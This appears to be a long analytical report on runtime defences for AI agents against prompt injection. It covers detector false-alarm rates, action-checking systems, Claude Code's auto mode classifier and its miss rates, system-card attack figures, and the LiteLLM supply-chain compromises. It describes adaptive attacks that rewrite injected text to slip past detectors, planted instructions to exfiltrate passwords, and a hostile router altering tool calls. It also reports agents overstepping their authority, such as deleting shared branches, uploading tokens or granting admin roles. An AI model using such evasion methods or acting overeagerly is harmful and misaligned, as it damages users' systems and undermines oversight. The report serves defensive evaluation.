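The detector blocked 94.5% of the original injected pages, and 1.4% of first attempts succeeded. If each later attempt had independently had the same chance of success, about 10% of attacks would have succeeded within eight attempts. In fact 60% did, so the attacker gained far more from revising the text than from the extra attempts alone.

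The detector still raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0. This could matter if failed attempts raise an alarm or the attacker has few chances. The attacker in the experiment had unusually good conditions, because it could reset the same task after every failure and received an account of what the agent had done. Someone who attacks a stranger's agent may not learn why an attempt failed, though anyone can practise on their own copy of a public product.

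Users might not notice a successful attack. Some attacks aimed to change something, such as a file or message, and 194 of these succeeded despite the detector. In 182 of those 194, the agent also completed the user's task.

### The cost of false alarms

These tests contain roughly as many attacks as harmless pages, but an agent at work reads mostly harmless text. Suppose that one tool result in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million results:

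- 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

The operator receives about 10,089 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real. At this detection rate, half of the alarms would be real only if the detector flagged about one in 11,000 harmless results.

The assumed detector is good. At a stricter setting, with false positive rates of 0.8–1.2%, BrowseSafe-Guard detects about 97% of attacks in HTML but only 83–84% in the other two text views. Nobody knows how often real tool results are malicious, and the rate surely differs between an agent that reads public web pages and one that reads a company's own database. If one result in 100 were malicious, the assumed detector would raise about 19,000 alarms per million results, and nearly half would be real attacks.

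Logged alarms take up reviewers' time, and alarms that trigger a block also interrupt the agent. If an agent reads 40 harmless results per task, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag at least one of them in about 33% of tasks, assuming independent errors. An operator could send flagged results to a slower second check instead of blocking them immediately, which would help most if the two checks made different mistakes.

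Runtime checks can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks, and several experiments have measured this effect. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from AgentDojo's published runs, which used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A classifier that screened for injections reduced the attack success rate to 7.9%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. This classifier ends the whole task when it detects an injection, so a single false alarm makes the agent fail.

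*BrowseSafe++* suggests that a milder response to an alarm reduces an agent's utility less. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked only the flagged page, and the agent lost about seven points of utility. The tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the smaller loss to the response alone, but an operator can change how a proxy responds to an alarm more easily than they can change a detector's error rates.

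*CT0* (2026) compared several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. One guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but the agent completed only 13 of 32 harmless tasks, down from 23. A second guard allowed only 2 successful attacks, and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks. The second guard was clearly better in this test, though the two look similar on attack success rates alone.

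In the same test, a set of fixed patterns stopped all 64 attacks. This is weak evidence that patterns work in general, because the test used only two fixed attacks, and anyone who knows them can write patterns for them. The patterns also reduced the number of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 42 to 18 of 64. Stopping an attack therefore doesn't guarantee that the user's task gets done, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt an agent may succeed just by triggering its defences.

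A classifier can also make no difference. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) used the PromptGuard scanner to screen tool results in a simulated banking test. The agent made unauthorised transfers in four of six attacked runs, both with and without the scanner. In the other two runs, it never read the malicious text. Six runs are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result gives operators a reason to test a scanner on their own tasks.

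### Checks on actions

An attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, but stealing money still requires a payment to the attacker's account. Some defences therefore check what the agent is about to do and why, instead of trying to recognise hostile text.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, describe such a system, which they built at ByteDance. It works in four steps:

1. It records the agent's prompts, tool calls and tool results as a graph.
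2. A language model infers which earlier texts led to each part of a proposed tool call.
3. The system labels data by how confidential it is and how far its source can be trusted, and passes these labels along the graph.
4. Before the tool runs, fixed rules check the labels, and a violation stops the agent.

In the support-ticket example, the outside address came from the ticket. A rule that forbids untrusted text from causing the agent to send customer data would block the email, even if nothing in the ticket's wording looked suspicious. To enforce this rule, the system needs to see the whole conversation and be able to intervene before the tool call runs. It could work inside the harness or in an LLM proxy that holds back proposed tool calls.

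Wang and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare AgentArmor with two other systems that restrict actions. Progent uses a policy for each task to limit which tools the agent may call and how. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and controls where data may flow within it.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% | |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% | 20.9 seconds |
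| Progent | 2% | 64% | 11.2 seconds |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% | 46.7 seconds |

All three stopped nearly every attack in the suite, so they differed mainly in how much ordinary work they allowed. AgentArmor allowed the most, although researchers at ByteDance, its developer, ran the comparison. Its accuracy varied with the agent's model. With GPT-4o, it stopped 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, across nine kinds of fixed attack, and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless runs. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, these figures were 85% and 8%.

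Most of AgentArmor's failures came from tasks in which the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. AgentArmor then treats the file as trusted, including any instructions an attacker has added. An optional setting forbids agents from following instructions in files, which stops more attacks but also blocks legitimate tasks. A language model acting as judge has the same difficulty with these tasks.

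Wang and colleagues describe AgentArmor as insensitive to adaptive attacks, but they tested only fixed ones. Their claim may be too strong, because the language model that infers the links between texts and actions has to read the attacker's text. They acknowledge that errors in this step could let attacks through.

*NOMOS* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a system that translates written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo, the system reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero but lowered the completion of harmless tasks by 8.3 points. Under attack, the agent completed 67.4% of users' tasks with this system, more than with any of the alternatives in the comparison.

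One of those alternatives is a simple tool filter, in which a model reads the user's request before the agent starts and selects the tools the agent may use. In the *NOMOS* test, the filter reduced attack success to 11.8% but lowered completion of harmless tasks by 20.8 points, because it removed tools that some tasks needed. In the runs that *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* recalculated, the filter reduced attack success to 6.5% with no measurable drop in completion of harmless tasks. A filter this simple is worth trying, but its effect on harmless tasks evidently varies too much to predict from a published average.

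The main gap in this research is that few studies use adaptive attacks. In November 2026, Toyoda and colleagues reported finding only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces a policy. The monitor, Progent, withstood the attack, but the test used a single attack template on AgentDojo. There is still much less evidence that checks on actions resist a determined attacker than that text classifiers fail against one.

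Checks on actions also can't help when the harm involves no forbidden action. Toyoda and colleagues cite several papers in which an agent did something harmful while staying within its permissions. An attacker may also want only to change what the agent tells its user, for example by making it summarize a page falsely, and a rule on tool calls can't block a wrong answer. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks of this kind succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 41% of tasks, compared with 8% for attacks that had to change a file, message or other stored data.

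## What operators report about runtime checks in use

Companies that run agents every day can measure what a test suite can't, such as how often a check interrupts real work and which harmful actions it misses. Anthropic has published detailed figures of this kind for auto mode, a runtime check in Claude Code. Anthropic has an interest in showing that the check is safe, because it sells Claude Code and customers use the agent more when they can leave it running.

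### How auto mode works

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these prompts, and people who face many prompts stop reading them closely. Users could avoid the prompts with a sandbox, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability. They could also turn off all permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations. In auto mode, software makes the approval decisions instead of the user.

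Runtime checks also address dangers other than prompt injection. In cases from Anthropic's internal log, an agent deleted code branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. No attacker was involved in these cases. The agent was trying to finish the user's task and did more than the user had authorised, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

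Auto mode combines two checks:

- **A probe on tool results.** It scans each file, web page or other result before the agent's model receives it. If the text resembles an injection, the probe adds a warning that tells the model to treat the text as suspect and return to the user's request. The text itself still reaches the model.
- **A classifier on actions.** This is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, that judges a proposed action before it runs and can block it.

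Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes elsewhere on the machine. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that allows every Python command.

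The exemption for project files can leave harmful edits unchecked. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which agents often edited files when the command-line tool they expected was missing. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something (93 actions), and the classifier checked none of them. The figure is secondhand, and it probably doesn't apply to ordinary work because the test used deliberately ambiguous permissions. Still, an edit to a project's deployment settings can cause harm the next time somebody deploys it.

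### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier, for example with a claim that the user had already approved an action.

Claude Code also removes all tool results from the classifier's input, so text on a web page can mislead the classifier only if the agent copies it into a tool call. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to send the project's stored passwords to an outside address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the command to send the passwords and a user request that doesn't mention sending them, which is enough to block the command.

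This design makes it harder to trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different inputs. It did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also received explanations and tool results. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A check evidently needs the user's messages, but more context doesn't always make it more accurate.

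The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can assess the script's text from the earlier tool call. This helps against the file-writing trick that Zha and colleagues describe. It helps less with a script that was already on the machine, because the script's contents would appear only in a tool result, if at all.

The instructions also treat anything the user didn't request as unauthorised. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches on a shared server. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository in use and has more than 20 rules against actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs and deploying to production. Operators can edit these rules and list other services they trust.

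When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

Sub-agents need extra checks. Inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look authorised. The classifier checks the task when the main agent hands it over. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back, in case the sub-agent followed instructions planted in something it read.

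### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second reasons at length about the same information before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors with and without the second stage.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
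| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In a session with 200 checked calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block 17 on average, and both stages together fewer than one. Even with both stages, about 55% of such sessions would include at least one wrong block, assuming independent errors, so auto mode would be hard to use if every block ended the session.

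The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage and to decide what input the classifier should receive, so the miss rate would probably be somewhat higher on new cases.

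In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes. The classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history, which the user had not mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. The uncertainty is about what the user meant, so more information about the action wouldn't resolve it.

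Anthropic concludes that auto mode is substantially better than turning off all checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action.

### The August 2026 study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode. By then, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic ran an experiment to find out whether people notice a dangerous command.

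A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a custom test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

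| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier caught 937 (89%). Anthropic published these totals and the counts for the two cases of disagreement, and the other two counts can be calculated from them. If a tester and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, six more than the classifier alone.

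The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is good evidence that frequent prompts tire the people who answer them.

The study is less informative about how well people can review. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, so they may have approved commands more readily than an engineer responsible for a live system. They also saw only a long series of mostly routine prompts. In normal use, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. A team that asks for approval rarely, and only for important decisions, might get much better reviews than the testers gave.

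The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which should make them easier for a classifier to recognise than overeager actions, but auto mode allowed 116 of them. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used, or how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

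### Figures from everyday use

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an unrequested action at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

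This comparison uses real work, but users chose which mode to run and may have chosen different modes for different tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily for minor reasons, the share with serious harm will be lower even if auto mode prevents nothing. The result is consistent with auto mode reducing harm, but it doesn't establish how much.

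The payroll company Gusto, which uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish either claim because it counts correct and wrong blocks together. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls each.

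Anthropic's account of three actions that auto mode stopped among its own staff is more informative about the kinds of mistake it can catch:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
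- When a user asked for read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Narrower permissions could have prevented some of these actions, particularly the last.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Such facts matter because the same command to upload code can be routine or a leak, depending on the destination.

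Apollo then repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never received. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the new attacks suggests that the added context helped generally, although the combined figure includes the attacks Anthropic used to make the changes.

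### Separating the model from the runtime check

A low attack success rate can come from the model's own resistance, from the runtime check, or from both. Developers sometimes report results with and without the added checks in a system card, the document they publish about a new model's abilities and safety.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is now mainly of historical interest. It includes a test in which the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface and an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each goal. Safeguards nearly halved the success rate of a single attempt, from 17.8% to 9.7%. Over 200 attempts, the attacker still achieved 57.1% of the goals at least once, compared with 78.6% without safeguards.

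In coding tasks, the same model resisted every attack even without safeguards, so there were no successful attacks for the added checks to prevent. Results for one use of an agent don't carry over to another.

The card also gives a rare figure on false positives. Anthropic's new safeguards for browser use produced 15 times fewer of them in real traffic than the previous version. With Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in about three of 389 browser test scenarios under the new safeguards, up from about one under the old ones. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and the reduction in false positives would matter to every user.

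Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning turned on. The added check was the probe in the first two settings and full auto mode in the browser.

| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with check | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with check |
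|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Graphical interface | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

In coding, switching to the newer model reduced attack success by a factor of about 13, while adding the probe reduced it by a factor of about three with either model. The newer model also made a far larger difference than the probe on the graphical interface. An operator who could choose only one would do better with the newer model.

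In the browser tests, by contrast, the older model with auto mode resisted attacks better than the newer one without it. Auto mode reduced successful attacks on the older model, Opus 4.8, from 31.5% of attempts to one in 1,290. Operators shouldn't rely on a capable model to resist injections by itself, because 29.7% of browser attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards. With auto mode, none did.

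The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports zero successful attacks as a result for Opus 5, but the model achieved this only with auto mode. When the model ran by itself, at least one attack succeeded in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios.

These tests also have weaknesses. Anthropic optimised the coding attacks against older models and then reused them on Opus 5, so some of its apparent gain in coding may disappear against an attacker that adapts to it. The card also calls the browser test adaptive, but describes a curated set of environments that already contain attacks, so it isn't clear that anyone revised those attacks to get past auto mode. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, finding no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The tables also don't report how many harmless tasks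 the checks disrupted.

The probe's benefit varied too. With Mythos 5, it lowered the share of successful coding attacks from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 of 40. This may be chance, since the model's behaviour varies between runs.

Anthropic has released newer models since then, so the July percentages may not apply to a current agent. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card for two of the newer models.

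### OpenAI's Codex

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and a competing product, OpenAI's Codex, as of 17 July 2026. The test used 72 scenarios with indirect injections that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a data leak or a fraudulent payment. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, so each model faced 720 attempts.

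| Agent | Success without a runtime check | Success with the runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, average of recent models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto-review, the runtime check in Codex, reduced successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by about 69%. Auto mode made a much smaller measured difference because the Claude models already resisted nearly every attack without it. If the average covers the three models that Anthropic names, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode. None succeeded with it, but that result is mostly evidence about the models.

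Anthropic paid for the test and competes with OpenAI, so the comparison between the two companies needs some caution. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out any safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and GPT-5.6 Sol is older than the GPT-6 Astra that Chen and colleagues tested. The effect of Auto-review on one model is more reliable than the ranking of the two products, because the comparison with and without Auto-review used the same agent and attacks.

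In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported successful attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that the fixed test set had not shown (Willison, 2026).

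## Incidents in which the scanner or the proxy was the way in

Attackers have good reasons to target scanners and LLM proxies. A scanner in a build pipeline may run next to the credentials for publishing the finished software, and an LLM proxy stores the keys to every model account it serves. In 2026, attackers twice put malware into releases of the LLM proxy LiteLLM, and the first time they got in through the image scanner Trivy.

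LiteLLM wrote much of the public record of both attacks. It has an interest in how the attacks look, but it admits several embarrassing mistakes in its reports, and outside researchers who analysed the malware agree on the main facts.

### March 2026: a poisoned scanner

On 19 March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP used an automated account of the Trivy project to release a malicious version of the scanner. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also attached the malicious code to 75 of the 76 version labels of Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made component that runs the scanner in a build pipeline. A project that requested an older version by its label could have received the malware.

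LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its own software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give the company's understanding of what went wrong. The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it ran the poisoned one. Every step, from testing to publishing, shared one environment, which also held long-lived publishing credentials in environment variables, settings that programs running there can read. The poisoned scanner could therefore read the credentials and send them to the attackers.

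At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python libraries. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to the security company Integrity360. The attackers uploaded both versions directly, so the malicious code did not appear in LiteLLM's public source code.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware was in the proxy's server code in version 1.82.7. Version 1.82.8 also had a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so any Python program on the machine could trigger the theft. The malware collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers. It encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that LiteLLM doesn't own.

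Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. Integrity360 says researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after a bug made it start copies of itself until their machine crashed. That was 69 minutes after the first upload, which is hard to reconcile with the 40-minute figure unless FutureSearch had installed the package before the quarantine and identified the cause later.

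A team checking whether it installed the malware should assume the longer period. LiteLLM's own advice extends that period to 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages.

LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build installs fixed versions of its dependencies and never fetched the malicious packages. A team that built its own image that day without specifying a LiteLLM version could have included the malware. A team that had never chosen LiteLLM could also have included it, because some agent frameworks and MCP servers install LiteLLM as a dependency.

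The number of victims is uncertain. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. These figures estimate possible exposure rather than confirmed thefts. G DATA (2026), a security company, says that the names of affected companies emerged only that month, in a report by CloudSEK. It also warns that thieves may wait before using stolen credentials. A company that learned of its exposure in August would have left its keys usable for five months unless it had already replaced them.

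### October 2026: an official, signed release

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. It separated security scans from publishing, replaced some long-lived credentials with temporary ones and began signing its container images. A signature lets users check that an image came from LiteLLM's pipeline and that nobody has altered it since. These changes addressed the weaknesses exploited in March, but in October attackers took control of the pipeline itself and used it to build and sign their malware.

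*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives LiteLLM's account of the causes and corrects some of the company's earlier updates. The table adds details from three other sources. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) is a summary on a Korean developers' forum. *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (Socket, 2026) is an early warning from a company that sells protection against malicious packages. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) covers the aftermath.

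| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes a configuration file containing a master key. It soon removes the file but doesn't revoke the key. |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter LiteLLM's agent platform and takes a GitHub access token. |
| 13 October | Someone registers litellm.dev, the domain that later receives the stolen data. |
| 21 October, 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI. |
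| 11:46 | The first malicious container images appear. |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release. |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops distributing the package. |
| 13:41 | Socket publishes its warning. |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images. |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen AWS credentials. |

LiteLLM noticed the exposed key in May and identified it as one to revoke, but nobody finished revoking it, so it still worked 136 days later. A better secret scanner would therefore have made no difference.

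The agent platform made this mistake much worse. It was an experimental system in which agents proposed changes to code on GitHub, so it needed an access token. Its token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, gave control over every repository, and worked without a further two-factor check. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. With a narrower token, the attacker would have gained much less from breaking into the platform.

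The attacker used the owner's token to add commands to LiteLLM's automated builds that sent out the builds' stored secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to make the release system build from a repository the attacker controlled. The system's restrictions blocked approval of this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off.

Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker used one stolen token for each step. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate tokens to attract less attention in the logs.

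*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) analyses the package for SafeDep, which sells protection against malicious packages. The package installed three files that were absent from the public source code, two of which ran whenever Python started. The files stole the kinds of credentials taken in March, along with browser passwords, access tokens for AI coding tools and the model providers' keys in the proxy's database. They also installed a backdoor that looked up a server's address every hour, then downloaded and ran code from that server.

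This time, the official container images also contained the malware. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) lists the affected labels, including "latest", "main-stable" and the version number. Labels such as "latest" move to a new image with each release, so a team whose servers fetched "latest" at every restart could have received the malware without deciding to upgrade. Companies that used LiteLLM's private registry for enterprise customers were unaffected.

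Martin reports that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads. Park points out that this figure includes copies made by mirrors and automated build systems, so the number of infected machines could be much lower. But the count covers PyPI and leaves out anyone who received the malware in a container image.

The attacker tested which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could run. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense, which security companies call LLMjacking. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the release.

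### Proxies that let strangers in

Attackers can get in through an open proxy without poisoning a release. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a Wiz survey of 3,074 LiteLLM proxies on the public internet, of which 9.6% (about 295) accepted the default master key or required no key.

Wiz sells a CNAPP, so it benefits when companies worry about exposed cloud services. The measurement is straightforward, because a server either accepts the default key or doesn't. But the sample includes only proxies reachable from the internet. Many companies keep theirs on an internal network, so the survey doesn't establish that a tenth of all LiteLLM installations are open.

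An intruder with a proxy's master key can use the company's model accounts. Wiz found that the intruder could also take over the server through the feature that lets administrators write their own checks for hostile text. LiteLLM runs these checks as Python code, and in the vulnerable versions that code could gain full control of the machine.

Wiz also found a flaw in how LiteLLM checked access to MCP tools. Strangers could open a session without a valid key and use whatever tools the operator's settings made available. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by September. Wiz recorded attempts on decoy servers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* says the flaw affects versions before 1.84.0. LiteLLM has patched it, along with the flaw in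 custom checks.

In April, LiteLLM, a proxy that people install partly to stop prompt injection, disclosed an older and more familiar kind of flaw, an SQL injection vulnerability in the code that verifies keys.

A bug in how LiteLLM logged checks also exposed secrets. If a custom check returned the whole request as its result, LiteLLM could copy the request's headers into its logs, including API keys that anyone with access to the logs could then read. David C and the NCSC both recommend keeping detailed records of an agent's activity, and this bug is a reason to remove credentials from those records and restrict who can read them.

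On 12 June, a network monitor detected an intrusion into a LiteLLM server. According to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026), the server had downloaded cryptocurrency-mining software and kept contacting known mining services. Darktrace, which sells the monitoring service, raised the alarm before the server went offline. This shows that runtime monitoring can detect a hijacked proxy, but mining is relatively easy to notice because it produces repeated connections to known addresses, while a single upload of stolen keys to a new domain leaves much less evidence.

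LiteLLM has since had the security company Trail of Bits review its code. On 23 November, LiteLLM announced that it would release fixes from the review over the next three to four weeks, so some were probably still outstanding in early December. Fixes for the most severe flaws go to its private registry first, because attackers can use AI agents to work out a flaw from a published fix. This protects customers with access to that registry, but everyone else is left running the vulnerable code until the public release.

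### Proxies run by somebody else

Some developers buy access to models through another company's router, a service that forwards requests to several providers, instead of running their own proxy. A dishonest operator needs no malware on the developer's machine, because the agent sends the router the whole conversation by design. Encryption doesn't prevent this. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate connection to the provider.

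The router could copy any password or access key in the conversation, and it could also change the model's reply. Sidik and Rokach's proxy deletes forbidden tool calls before they reach the harness, and a hostile router in the same position could insert one. For example, if the model proposes a command that installs a well-known library, the router could replace the library's name with that of a malicious package, and the harness would run the altered command as though the model had written it.

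A router could do this rarely, for example only when an agent runs without asking for approval, so a customer who tested it with a few ordinary requests would find nothing wrong.

Checks in the harness still apply to the altered command. A rule that permits only approved packages would block the malicious one, and a user who reads the command might notice the change. A language model acting as judge is less reliable if its requests go through the same router, because the router could also alter the judge's verdict. If the provider signed each complete reply, the harness could detect any change by checking the signature.

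One proposed remedy is to run the router on attested hardware. The processor hides the router's memory from the machine's owner, measures the router's program when it loads, and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip. Before sending a request, the agent's software compares the measurement with that of a version its developers trust. This prevents the owner from secretly substituting a program that steals data.

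Attestation identifies the running program, but someone still has to establish that it is safe. In October, LiteLLM's official pipeline produced the malicious version. An agent that trusted every official release would have accepted a router running that version, even on attested hardware. Accepting only versions that an independent reviewer had inspected would have been safer, but the agent would have had to wait for each review.

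### Which controls could have noticed

None of the published accounts gives detection rates for these attacks across several controls. The table's entries on what each control could have caught are therefore inferences from the attackers' actions.

| Control | March release | October release | Open or flawed proxy | Dishonest router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scan | After an advisory existed | After an advisory existed | Published flaws in the installed version | No |
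| Proof that the official pipeline built the release | Yes, if available | No | No | No |
| LLM proxy | No | No | Some misuse, if its logs are intact | No |
| List of permitted network destinations | Could have blocked the upload of stolen data | Could have blocked the upload of stolen data | Could have blocked connections to mining services | No, because the router is a permitted destination |
| Kernel-level monitor | Could have recorded the theft | Could have recorded the theft | Could have recorded an unfamiliar program | Effects of an altered command |

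Image scans had no advisory to match when the malicious versions first appeared. At 14:30 UTC on 25 March, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) linked to two advisories about the March attack. By then almost 28 hours had passed since the first upload, and PyPI had already removed the packages. The advisories may have appeared somewhat earlier.

A later scan with an updated database was still worth running, because it could find the package in images that teams had built before PyPI removed it. The team would then need to replace every credential that the affected machines could reach, because removing the malware doesn't disable stolen keys.

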